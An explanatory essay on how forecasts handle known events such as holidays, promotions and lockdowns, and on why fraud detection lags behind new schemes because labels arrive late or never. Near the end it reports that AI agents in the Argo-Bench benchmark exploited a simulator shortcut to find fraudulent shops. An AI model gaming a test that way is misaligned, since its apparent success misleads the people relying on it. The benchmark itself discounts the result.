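Suppose a bakery sells 100 trays of buns on an ordinary spring day and 500 on the day before Easter, which fell on 30 March in 2024, 19 April in 2025 and 4 April in 2026. A model that averages sales for the same date in 2024 and 2025 would forecast 300 trays for 30 March 2026, 300 for 19 April and 100 for 4 April. The bakery would bake 200 trays too many on each of two ordinary days and 400 too few on the day before Easter.

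*Modeling Holiday Effect on Retail Demand Forecasting* (Xu, 2026) reviews 42 studies and sorts holidays by how their timing changes from year to year. Some always fall on the same weekday at about the same time of year, such as Britain's bank holiday on the last Monday in May. An ordinary seasonal pattern can often capture these. Xu includes Easter in this group, but Easter can move by almost five weeks, which is too far for such a pattern to capture its effect on the bakery's demand. Other holidays have a fixed date, so their weekday changes. One study of German electricity demand found that these holidays had no distinct effect when they fell on a Sunday. Ramadan follows the lunar calendar and moves through the seasons, so a model also has to separate its effect from that of the weather.

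A simple remedy is to give the model a covariate for each holiday that counts the days to its nearest occurrence. Marthaler's *Tis the Season...to be Bayesian!* describes such a model from Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer. For 12 February, for example, the inputs might be 49 days after Christmas and 60 days before Easter. The model uses a curve to turn each count into an effect, with five numbers that set the curve's height, width, sharpness, lopsidedness and peak position. Because the days are counted from the holiday, the curve shifts when the holiday's date changes. For Google searches for "Santa Claus", the curve climbs for about a week, peaks on the evening of 24 December and then falls sharply.

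Five years of daily sales contain more than 1,800 days but only five Christmases, so a flexible model can easily fit random variation as a holiday effect. Marthaler's model therefore assumes that most holidays have little effect on a given series, and estimates a larger effect only when the data clearly support one.

The calendar also has to include the events that cause the peaks. Marthaler tested the model on Google searches for "fireworks" using a list of American holidays. The list did not include Guy Fawkes Day, which people in Britain celebrate with fireworks on 5 November, so the model attributed the November peak to Halloween. This barely harmed the forecast, because the two dates are always five days apart. The error matters more when the date of the true cause can shift relative to the holiday. The same model attributed the September peak in searches for "pumpkin spice" to Labor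 Day, although the more likely cause was the return of a Starbucks drink. If Starbucks changed its launch date, the forecast peak would stay near Labor Day.

### DoorDash's two-stage method

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, forecasts orders to decide how many drivers it needs and when to offer them extra pay. Its model used many decision trees to forecast orders by averaging similar past days. *How DoorDash Improves Holiday Predictions via Cascade ML Approach* (Akkoyun and Danish, 2023) explains why this works badly for holidays. Each holiday occurs only once a year, so a tree that avoids very small groups puts different holidays in the same group. In the article's simplified example, orders fall by 50 per cent on Thanksgiving and 25 per cent on the Fourth of July, but the tree forecasts a fall of 35 per cent for both.

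DoorDash's solution was to take the holiday effect out of the data before training the main model, and put it back afterwards. Here is how it works for one neighbourhood, with invented order numbers:

1. Last year the neighbourhood placed 150 orders on an ordinary Thursday and 100 on Thanksgiving, so the holiday multiplier is 150/100 = 1.5. DoorDash estimates these multipliers with a separate linear regression for each small group of postal districts and part of the day.
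2. The software multiplies past Thanksgiving orders by 1.5, which gives a series with no visible holiday, and trains the main model on that series.
3. The main model forecasts ordinary demand for this Thanksgiving. Business has grown, so the forecast is 180 orders. The software divides by 1.5 and gets 120.

Akkoyun and Danish describe a multiplier of 1.5 as a 50 per cent fall in orders, but going from 150 to 100 is a fall of one third.

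The correction also improves forecasts for ordinary days after the holiday. Suppose the main model simply averages the last three Thursdays.

| Thursday | Actual orders | Orders with the holiday effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before Thanksgiving | 180 | 180 |
| One week before | 180 | 180 |
| Thanksgiving | 120 | 180 |
| Forecast for the week after | 160 | 180 |

Without the correction, the forecast for the following Thursday is 20 orders too low, because the model treats the holiday as evidence of weak demand. DoorDash could have avoided this by deleting the holiday or modeling it separately, but the main model would then have lost its most recent data. If Thanksgiving brings 130 orders instead of 120, the corrected figure is 195, which suggests that ordinary demand is still growing.

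Over Christmas, the forecast error was between 10 and 20 per cent of order volume, down from between 60 and 70 per cent for the same kind of tree model given simple holiday markers. Thanksgiving improved by a similar amount. The average improvement over a year of holidays was much smaller, at 10 percentage points.

DoorDash found it much harder to show that better forecasts improved its service. Drivers can move to a neighbouring area for extra pay, which makes comparisons between nearby areas unreliable, and an experiment on whole markets would have needed at least a year to cover enough holidays. The company relied mainly on replaying past holidays, and estimated that it could cut the orders lost to poor service at Thanksgiving and Christmas by about 25 per cent. Better forecasts could also make the service worse, because DoorDash adds extra pay when its forecasts are uncertain, and a more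 accurate forecast could reduce that pay and leave too few drivers.

Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition*, found that Amazon's forecasts stayed too high after promotions and holidays had raised sales. The models already received the dates of these events, but that did not stop the sales peaks from distorting later forecasts.

Their new model, SPADE, replaces sales during a known peak with the last ordinary value before it and forecasts the peaks in a separate part of the network. In tests on hundreds of millions of products, this reduced the error after peaks by 4.5 per cent overall and by 30 per cent for the worst-affected products. Unlike DoorDash's correction, the replacement discards any information a peak might contain about ordinary demand.

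### Promotions and borrowed sales

A shop schedules its own promotions, so it knows about them further in advance than almost any other event. It can give the model the dates and discounts as future covariates.

A yes-or-no marker for an event leaves out details that can affect demand. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *EventCast* that a sale with free delivery on every order can have a very different effect from one with a one-dollar minimum for free delivery. In their system, which ByteDance has used since March 2025, a language model turns the company's campaign calendars, holiday schedules and offer rules into short summaries for the forecasting model. Such detail is especially useful when events overlap. In one example, promotions raise demand during Ramadan, but demand drops steeply at the festival that follows, when people turn to religious events and businesses pause.

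In tests over ten months in four countries, EventCast's average error in event periods was up to 57 per cent lower than the best rival system's. The paper gives this figure as a maximum in one place and an average in another, so the typical gain is unclear.

Even if the shop describes a promotion perfectly, it can misread the results of earlier ones. Shoppers who see cheap coffee buy several packets and then buy none for a month. Van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink found in *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data* (2004) that, on average, about a third of the extra sales from promotions came from other brands, a third from other weeks, and a third from a real increase in purchases of that kind of product.

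Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packets of a coffee brand a week and sells 300 extra in a promotion week. By these proportions, shoppers would otherwise have bought 100 of the extra packets in other weeks. If those purchases would all have been made in the next four weeks, sales in that period fall to 75 packets a week. If the shop still orders 100 a week, it will have 100 unsold packets at the end of the four weeks. Some of these purchases may instead come from the weeks before the promotion, if shoppers expect it and wait.

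This dip is hard to see in store sales data. In another paper, van Heerde and colleagues called its absence one of the mysteries of the field. In *The post-promotion dip puzzle*, Hendel and Nevo (2004) found that the dip was there, but that advertising and special displays had an opposite effect that hid it. Someone who models only total sales could therefore conclude that shoppers don't stockpile.

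The mistake is larger when a shop uses temporary sales to forecast the effect of a permanent price cut. *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (Hendel and Nevo, 2006), a study of household purchases, found that ignoring stockpiling made estimates of price sensitivity 30 per cent too high. If a model estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 2.6 per cent, the lasting effect would be about 2 per cent. A forecast based on the town's week-long trial of a road charge would instead underestimate the lasting effect.

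### Promotions timed to expected demand

Shops also time promotions according to demand, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a promotion from the effect of the season. Suppose a shop sells 200 tubs of ice cream in a hot week and 100 in a cool one, and a promotion always adds 20 per cent. Half of all weeks are hot, and half have a promotion.

| Timing of promotions | Average sales with promotion | Average sales without | Apparent effect |
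|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in hot weeks | 216 | 120 | +80% |
| 80% in cool weeks | 144 | 180 | −20% |

If the manager tends to promote ice cream in hot weather, the promotions appear four times as effective as they are. If the manager uses promotions to lift sales in cool weeks, they appear to drive customers away. Neither error matters much while the shop keeps timing its promotions the same way, because the model has learned what usually happens in a promotion week, but the forecasts fail when that timing changes.

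Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, found this problem in forecasts of demand for railway tickets. The railway had raised prices when it expected busy trains, so high prices and high demand appeared together in the data. Two leading types of model were accurate at the prices the railway had charged. But when the researchers raised every price for one train by 30 per cent, both models predicted that more people would travel.

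In the ice-cream example, the shop can remove the bias by comparing hot weeks with other hot weeks. When many things influence demand, a more general method is to use everything known beforehand to predict the discount the shop would usually give and the sales it would usually make. The model then measures how the difference between actual and predicted sales changes with the difference between the actual and predicted discount. This works only if the data include the reasons behind the manager's choices. If the manager acted on a private hunch about the weather, the bias remains.

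Researchers at the fashion retailer Zalando tested a version of this method in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023). It predicted real sales more accurately than conventional models when discounts followed a new policy, but slightly less accurately when they followed the old one. A company that tests models only on sales under its old policy could therefore pick the wrong model for setting new discounts.

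No method can make up for a lack of variety in the data. Crasson and colleagues note that sellers usually keep prices close to a typical level, so the records contain little information about the effect of a much higher or lower price. A shop that has never cut the price of coffee by more than a fifth has to extrapolate to forecast a half-price sale.

### Amazon's forecasting model

In 2025 Amazon announced a model that forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. According to Amazon, earlier systems used sales history, while the new one adds time-specific information such as weather patterns and holiday schedules. It also accounts for regional differences, such as demand for sunscreen in Cape Cod in summer and for ski goggles in Boulder in winter. Amazon was then using it in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil.

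Amazon says the model contributed to a 10 per cent improvement in long-term national forecasts for deal events and a 20 per cent improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. It gives no breakdown of these figures and doesn't say how it measured the improvement or how large the error was before. A 10 per cent improvement might mean, for example, that an error of 30 per cent fell to 27.

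The figures also don't show how much of the gain came from knowing about holidays and weather. Amazon describes the system as a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data, so some of the gain may have come from a larger model or more training data. Holiday dates may not have been new to Amazon's forecasts, since Wolff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models then in use already received holidays and planned promotions.

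### Events with a known date and an unknown effect

DoorDash's multiplier requires at least one earlier instance of the holiday. For an event without one, a forecaster has to borrow from similar events. Xu describes a method called *partial pooling*, which combines the event's own record with the average for its group. In the simplest case,

forecast effect = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

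Here n is the number of past instances of the event, and k is the variance of the noise in one instance divided by the variance of the true effects across events in the group. When k is large, a single instance is unreliable, so the forecast should rely more on the group.

Suppose sports tournaments raise a city's hotel occupancy by 10 percentage points on average, and k is 1. If one tournament has come to the city once and raised occupancy by 20 points, the forecast for its return is 15 points. After three visits averaging 20 points, the forecast is 17.5. For a tournament that has never come, n is zero and the forecast is the group average, 10 points. That forecast should have a wide range, because the true effects vary within the group.

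The formula doesn't specify the group, and choosing it is often the hardest part. Hotels in the host cities knew the schedule of the summer 2026 football World Cup long in advance. The Hotel Association of New York City first expected $250 million to $300 million in extra revenue, based on a promise of 1.2 million visitors by FIFA, the tournament's organiser. Two weeks into the tournament, it cut this estimate to between $100 million and $150 million, according to its *World Cup Hotel Numbers Still Far Behind Projections* (2026).

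Hotel occupancy fell in several host cities during the World Cup, although hotels had hoped it would rise. In Atlanta, which hosted eight matches, occupancy was down 4 per cent in June and 10 per cent in July from a year earlier (Wenk, *Atlanta hotel occupancy dipped this summer during World Cup, new data show*, 2026). Miami's hotels also had lower occupancy and shorter stays, but they charged more on major match days (Elshahawy, *Good, not great*, 2026). Across the host cities as a whole, revenue per available room rose by between 24 per cent and more than 100 per cent on the first three match days (Schulz, *World Cup Week 1*, 2026).

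A comparison with the previous year doesn't isolate the effect of the World Cup, because fewer foreign tourists were visiting the United States anyway and other events overlapped with it. The New York association thinks basketball fans filled some of the rooms on the day of the first local match. Still, the figures show how a forecaster could know the date of an event and still misjudge the direction of its effect. Higher prices may have kept ordinary travellers away, so even an accurate count of football fans would not have been enough to forecast occupancy.

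Sellers can use advance bookings to correct such a forecast before the event. *The U.S.' Own Goal* (Schulz, 2026) describes Valerie Nozick, who rents out a property near Seattle and tripled the price for the tournament. About two months before it began, Nozick had no reservations and cut the price. Bookings then came, mostly from regular summer travellers. A baker can't correct a forecast this way, because few customers order buns in advance.

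### Spring 2020

The lockdowns of 2020 changed demand for almost everything at once. Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop has an item in stock. When shoppers began to clear the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs in mid-March, one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). By June it had recovered only to about 85 per cent.

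Instacart's model learned from several weeks of records showing whether workers had found each item, and in March most of those records still came from well-stocked shelves. This was a bigger problem than label delay, because workers mark each item as found or not found while they are in the shop. Instacart shortened the training window to at most ten days and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours.

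The company also made changes that required no new training. Instacart explains in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that the app offers an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent and the model still gives toilet paper an 80 per cent chance when the true figure is 40. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent for paper goods removes toilet paper from the app until the model's predictions improve, but customers also can't order it from shops that have plenty.

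Some forecasts took years to recover their accuracy. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods for predicting monthly visits to four American emergency departments. The average error was 3.9 per cent before the pandemic, 15.2 per cent in its first 25 months and 6.5 per cent in the next 14 months.

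Accuracy before the pandemic did not reliably indicate which method would be most accurate during it. At the three departments for adults, a seasonal method built into Microsoft Excel had the smallest error before the pandemic, at 2.2 per cent, and the largest during it, at 16.7 per cent.

A few businesses saw little change in forecast accuracy. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) found that forecasts for a Bosnian distributor's most popular products were about as accurate in the first year of the pandemic as in the year before. However, a full year's results can hide a few very bad weeks, and forecasts for less popular products have less data to learn from.

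### What notice of a lockdown could have changed

French electricity data can be used to estimate the value of advance notice. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), who worked at EDF, the country's main electricity supplier, replayed the lockdown period with about a dozen forecasting methods. One was the company's standard type of model, which forecasts demand from the calendar, the weather and recent consumption. The table shows the average percentage error of some of these methods.

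| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Standard model that adapts to new data | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, given the date of the break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Standard model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

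Comparing the second and third rows shows the value of knowing the date. Both methods adjust the standard model after each new measurement, but the one in the third row was also set to expect a large change on 16 March, with no information about its size or direction. This cut the error in the first month by about a quarter, because the model could give the unusual readings more weight at once instead of treating them partly as noise.

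Knowing the date of a lockdown helps little on the first day, when there are no new demand readings to rely on. Obst and colleagues therefore used data from Italy, which had locked down a week before France. They measured how an Italian model had to change to fit the new conditions, scaled that change to the size of French demand and applied it to the French model. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, about a third less than the standard model's 3,005 but still almost twice that model's usual error before the lockdown.

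The Italian precedent was useful as a starting point, but it soon went out of date and the model needed updating. Italy's consumption recovered faster than France's, and from mid-April the model that relied on Italian data did worse than the standard model with no adjustment. When Obst and colleagues updated the same model with French data, its error in that period fell from 6.09 to 1.72 per cent.

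Saturdays in France's own records were also a rougher precedent, because weekdays began to resemble them when offices and shops closed. Treating every day as a Saturday gave forecasts that were much too low, but most other methods' forecasts were too high, so adding the Saturday forecasts to the combination reduced the error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent.

A grocer with the same notice could have foreseen the direction of some changes, such as more meals at home. The size of the rush for toilet paper was much harder to predict, because shoppers were partly reacting to shelves that other shoppers had emptied. An announcement could even start the rush before the lockdown began. Other effects would probably not have occurred to anyone, even someone who knew the lockdown date. For example, Marthaler's model of Google searches missed a rise in searches for "chocolate" in March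 2020.

For such products, companies had to wait for data. *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* proposes that fashion retailers first forecast sales as if nothing had happened, then correct the forecasts using the first few weeks of sales during the crisis. This method resembles DoorDash's, but its multiplier is calculated from the event itself, so it can't correct the forecasts for those first weeks.

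Nobody could have known in March 2020 how long the changes would last. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) reports that even months after the lockdowns, it was unclear whether people would keep working from home and getting up later. The lockdowns also disrupted the yearly pattern in the records. A model that forecasts April 2021 from April 2020 will treat a month of closed offices as a normal spring, just as the bakery's model forecasts Easter sales for last year's date. Forecasters can prevent this by marking the lockdown weeks, but they still have to decide how much of the change to remove from the data.

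## Why does fraud detection lag behind new kinds of fraud?

A bank may not learn for months that a payment was fraudulent, and until then it can't use that payment to improve its fraud filter. Fraudsters also adapt to the filter, looking for another method when the bank blocks one.

### How a bank checks payments

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), describe a system modelled on one that a payment company used for European cards. It works like this:

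1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the bank has blocked the card.
2. Fixed rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse payments that are clearly suspicious.
3. The bank authorises the remaining payments. Software then compares each one with the cardholder's past spending, and a trained model estimates the probability that it is fraudulent.
4. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the riskiest payments and ask whether they made them. The answers give the system labels almost at once.
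5. Other payments get their labels later. If the cardholder disputes a payment, the label is "fraudulent". If nobody disputes it within a set time, the system counts it as genuine.
6. The software retrains the model every day on the labels that have arrived.

Investigators can check very few payments. The 2013 data that the team used had about 160,000 payments a day, 304 of them fraudulent, and the team assumed that investigators could handle 100 alerts. Even if every alert were correct, they would find only a third of the fraud. Cardholders would discover the rest when they read their statements.

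The quick labels also cover only payments that the model already rates as risky. If a new scheme gets low scores, nobody phones the cardholders, and the model gets no early evidence that its scores are wrong. Random checks would eventually reveal the scheme, but at this fraud rate 100 random calls a day would find about one fraud every five days. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) concludes that choosing checks entirely at random is not feasible in a real system. Insurers have a similar problem, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). They discover fraud only in the claims they investigate, so investigating familiar kinds of fraud leaves them less time to look for new ones.

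### The cost of waiting for labels

In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the label delay at Ant International, a payments company. Of the fraud reports on payments from April and May 2026, 66 per cent arrived within 30 days, 86 per cent within 60 and 94 per cent within 90. The true delays are slightly longer, because these figures leave out any reports that arrived after 26 October.

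Suppose a new scheme costs a bank $200,000 a week. It takes eight weeks for enough labels to arrive and two more to retrain, test and install the model, so the bank loses $2 million before the corrected model is in use. Doing the retraining, testing and installation instantly would save only $400,000, because the bank loses the other $1.6 million while it waits for labels. If an investigator spots the pattern after three weeks and writes a blocking rule by hand, that can limit the loss to about $600,000.

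This sum holds only if the scheme stays the same size. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in a Microsoft study, *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, that fraudsters who find a loophole place many more orders. If the weekly loss grew by 20 per cent each week, the total after ten weeks would be about $5.2 million.

Late labels also put errors into the training data. At Ant's reporting rate, a system that counts undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days would mislabel about a third of the frauds. Waiting 90 days would reduce that to 6 per cent, but the newest training data would be three months old. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mostly assumed a delay of seven days, which would be far too short for Ant.

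### Payments that never get a label

When a bank refuses a payment, the customer has no charge to dispute, so the bank never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get labels.

Payments without labels can outnumber those with them. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses eBay data with 2.06 million approved payments that have labels and 3.91 million blocked payments that don't. If a rule wrongly blocks every customer with a new type of phone, the records contain no evidence of the mistake unless some of those customers complain.

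Qu and colleagues trained a model on the blocked payments too, using the latest risk scores in place of labels. This made the model more accurate on later payments. But risk scores are estimates, and if they are too high for a group of honest customers, a model trained on them learns the same error.

To get real labels, Ant had three models score payments to small merchants for eight weeks in the summer of 2026 without stopping any, then waited for disputes. The 0.5 per cent of payments that its new model rated riskiest contained 30 per cent of the fraud, compared with 7 per cent for the old model's riskiest 0.5 per cent. The comparison was fair, but Ant had to accept fraud that the models could have stopped.

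Even the newest AI systems can easily make the mistake of treating past decisions as correct labels. In one simulated task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It counted a courier as a thief if the company had deactivated the courier's account or confirmed a theft. It then built a model that scored 0.93 at predicting these labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the labels were reliable in one direction only, so the score didn't show that the model could tell thieves from unlucky couriers. The task's instructions had recommended those labels, so the mistake wasn't entirely GPT-6 Astra's.

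### Training separately on quick and late labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) tested how best to combine the two kinds of label. It used 21.8 million card payments from late 2013 and early 2014, and 7.6 million from later in 2014. About 0.2 per cent of the payments were fraudulent.

The usual method trained a single model on 700 quick labels from the past week and about 2.5 million late ones from the 16 days before that, so the quick labels had little influence. The team instead trained one model on the quick labels and another on the late ones, and averaged their estimates. If the first model estimated a 90 per cent probability of fraud and the second 50 per cent, the combined estimate was 70 per cent.

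The table shows the share of the 100 daily alerts that were really fraudulent.

| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54% | 55% |
| Both kinds together | 56% | 56% |
| Quick labels only | 61% | 60% |
| Both kinds, in separate models | 70% | 66% |

On the 2013 data, the system found about 13 more frauds a day with separate training, using the same number of phone calls. The quick labels were valuable because they were recent and came from the riskiest payments, which the system most needs to rank correctly.

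The 2018 paper extended the work to more than 75 million payments. To simulate a sudden change, the team joined months that were not consecutive. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7 per cent with separate training, compared with 12.5 per cent for a model that used only late labels.

The team also tried a standard correction for selective labels, which gives less weight to the kinds of cases most likely to be selected. This made the alerts less accurate because investigators select the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the most useful examples.

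Separate training makes better use of the investigators' answers, but it doesn't change which payments investigators ask about. If both models give a new scheme low scores, the bank still has to wait for cardholders to complain. The system's alerts also became much less accurate in December 2013, probably because people shop differently before Christmas, which is a predictable change.

### Predicting errors before the labels arrive

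Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard put the usual label delay at one to six months. Their 2025 paper, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, proposes a system called PRODEM to detect that a fraud model is failing without waiting for labels.

PRODEM adds a second, more complex model, which learns from past cases to predict when the main model will be wrong. If the main model flags 1,000 payments as fraudulent and the second model predicts that 300 of those decisions are errors, PRODEM estimates 300 false alarms. It alerts the bank if estimated false alarms rise more than 25 per cent above their normal level, or if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls more than 25 per cent below its own.

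The team tested PRODEM on nine months of data from two large card issuers. One dataset had more than 3 million payments a month and the other had about 5 million accounts. They trained the main model on the first two months and the second model on the third month, then used the remaining six for the test.

Two of the four rival methods checked whether the distribution of the inputs had changed, and the other two looked for uncertain predictions by the main model. On the payments data, 66 per cent of the errors that PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64 per cent of all errors. For the better of the two uncertainty methods, the figures were 51 and 48 per cent. On both datasets, PRODEM detected in the fourth month of the test that the main model was failing. The rival methods detected this in the fifth or sixth month.

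PRODEM got the direction of every change right, but not always the size.

| Change over the six months | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: share of fraud value caught | −56% | −34% |
| Payments: false alarms | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value caught | −32% | −51% |
| Accounts: false alarms | +173% | +144% |

At losses of $200,000 a week, a month's warning would save the bank more than $800,000 if it knew how to respond. But PRODEM only indicates that the model is making more errors. Without labels, investigators still have to work out what the new fraud looks like.

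The test was also easier than real use. The second model learned from the errors of the third month and was put to use in the fourth, although a bank might not have all the labels for the third month until the ninth. As printed, the formula for the share of fraud value caught requires the total value of all fraud, which a bank wouldn't know yet. Because both main models deteriorated, the test gives little idea of how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was still working well.

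### Fraud that resembles ordinary spending

PRODEM's second model receives the same inputs as the main model, so neither can distinguish a fraudulent payment from a legitimate one with the same inputs.

Suppose a new fraud scheme adds 300 small supermarket payments a day to a bank's usual 160,000 payments. The total rises by less than 0.2 per cent, and the second model gives each new payment the same low chance of error as the legitimate ones around it. PRODEM's estimates therefore hardly change, even though the amount of fraud roughly doubles.

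*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this limitation on about 590,000 online payments. The tests simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels and introduced artificial changes. A set of label-free monitors detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only the relation between the inputs and fraud. PRODEM was not among these monitors, but the same limit applies to any method that relies on inputs alone.

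*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves a more general version. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, even if every payment the software approves today is honest at one and fraudulent at the other. Today's labels haven't arrived, so no one can use the records to tell the two banks apart. Any guarantee about current fraud therefore needs an assumption about how quickly fraud can change.

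Deng's remedy is to check a random sample of payments and add a safety margin that grows with the age of the labels. In tests on three public datasets, with the margin set to zero, software could handle between 67 and 84 per cent of cases. Including the random checks, staff had to review between 24 and 46 per cent of all cases, far more than the 0.06 per cent that investigators in Dal Pozzolo's example could check.

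More informative inputs can sometimes expose fraud that looks normal one payment at a time. Han and colleagues first train their model on unlabelled sequences of past payments, so it can learn patterns such as a quick change of card after a refusal and then needs far fewer labels. In a digital-wallet business, it did better with 76 examples of fraud than an otherwise identical model without this first step did with 732. In a randomised trial across several businesses, covering about 28 million payments, the value lost to disputed payments was 38 per cent lower than under the old system.

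Those results are for fraud in general, so they don't show how quickly the model would catch a new scheme. The model also has no history for new customers. In the small-merchant business, 77 per cent of payments had no such history. Some fraudsters build up a history on purpose by making routine payments before they misuse the account.

Another approach looks for weak warning signs that cluster in the same place. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes one such method, which needs no labels. In one day's data it found all 81 known fraudsters who showed a particular warning sign, and a stricter setting cut the number of suspicious merchants from 84 to 7 without missing any of those 81 fraudsters. But they were only 56 per cent of the known fraudsters, because the others didn't show the sign.

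Scams in which the victim makes the payment are especially hard to detect. If a caller posing as a bank employee persuades a customer to move their savings, the customer uses their own phone and the right password, so every identity check succeeds. The bank may notice that the recipient is new and the amount unusual, but the same is true of many legitimate payments, such as one to a builder. The bank may also wait longer than usual to learn that the payment was fraudulent, because the victim of a fake investment may believe in it for months.

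### An opponent who adapts

Fraudsters try to defeat the system that detects them, unlike a storm, which doesn't respond to forecasts, or most drivers, who respond to a road charge without trying to evade it. Every approval or refusal gives fraudsters information about the rules. Mao and colleagues write that fraudsters test detection systems constantly and move to another weakness soon after a merchant closes one. Banks therefore keep their blocking rules secret, and Dal Pozzolo's team could publish only a made-up example.

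Because fraudsters adapt, a test on past fraud overstates how well a new defence will work. Suppose criminals steal $100,000 a week through one method, and a new rule would have stopped all of it. If they can recover 60 per cent of that by switching to another method, the rule saves $40,000 a week. The test would still show a saving of $100,000, because the criminals in the old data weren't reacting to the rule.

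Because fraudsters adapt, the bank's labels also go out of date faster. By the time the bank receives the disputes from one scheme, its organisers may have moved on, leaving the retrained model good at catching a scheme that few people still use.

### The move to chip cards

Fraudsters' next move is sometimes predictable. American banks began replacing magnetic-stripe cards with chip cards in the 2010s. A chip makes a card much harder to copy, but it gives no protection when someone types a stolen card number into a website. The date of the main change was public well in advance. Liability shifted on 1 October 2015 to whichever party had not switched to chip cards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition*.

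The United States had a set date for its switch to chip cards, and other countries had already switched. *The U.S. adoption of computer-chip payment cards* (Sullivan, 2013) warned that fraud in those countries had moved to channels with weaker security. The Kansas City Fed later noted that in many countries, the fraud rate for payments without a physical card rose significantly right after the switch. American retail associations predicted the same for the United States, according to American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?*. However, a Kansas City Fed briefing (2013) called the effect on fraud patterns "hard to predict".

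Payments made without a physical card were already riskier than other card payments. In 2015, they made up 17 per cent of legitimate card payments by number but 45 per cent of fraudulent ones, according to slides from the Federal Reserve (2018).

As predicted, the first official figures after the change showed that fraud with physical cards fell in 2016 while remote fraud continued to grow (summarised in CUInsight's *The Fed’s fraud study reveals the expected and unexpected*). Chip cards can't explain all of that growth, because fraud was rising before they arrived. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) counts 14.0 million fraudulent credit-card payments in 2012 and 30.4 million in 2015.

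Fraud with physical cards fell less in the United States than the precedents suggested. In 2016 the American rate was still more than three times that of Australia, France or the United Kingdom, partly because fewer American payments used the chip, according to the Atlanta Fed (2020). *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that for one large class of debit-card payments, the rate of counterfeit fraud had not fallen and the overall rate of fraud with physical cards had risen.

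The card issuers prepared, and they benefited. By one estimate they had converted 80 per cent of debit cards to chips, and their rate of loss from debit fraud fell by about 28 per cent in 2016 (Security Magazine's *Debit Fraud Loss Rates Decline After Chip Cards Introduced*, reporting an industry study). In the class of payments Hayashi examined, losses on physical cards fell for issuers but rose for merchants and cardholders. Online merchants had the same warning, but chips did not protect them and they usually had to pay for the fraud. It is unclear how many strengthened their checks before October 2015.

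In September 2015, an online shop's fraud model could not have learned about the shift from the shop's records. The shop could still have hired more reviewers for the autumn or lowered the score at which it checked an order. To do either, it needed to know only the date and likely direction of the change.

### Measures before the first fraud

A company has the advantage of knowing about its new products before fraudsters do. Before a launch, staff can ask how someone might abuse the product, how much money they could take and how long it would be before anyone noticed. For example, a food-delivery company that plans to refund missing meals automatically should expect some people to claim refunds for meals they have eaten. It can allow one automatic refund per account each month and send other claims to staff. It can also record from the first day which accounts share an address.

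Simulated fraud can test such defences before there is any real fraud to learn from. But a simulation contains only the schemes its designers thought of, and it may make them too easy to find. In another Argo-Bench task, the fraudulent shops were exactly the ones whose refunds the simulator had added separately, which gave AI agents a shortcut. *Argo-Bench* therefore doesn't treat their success as evidence that the approach would work on real fraud.

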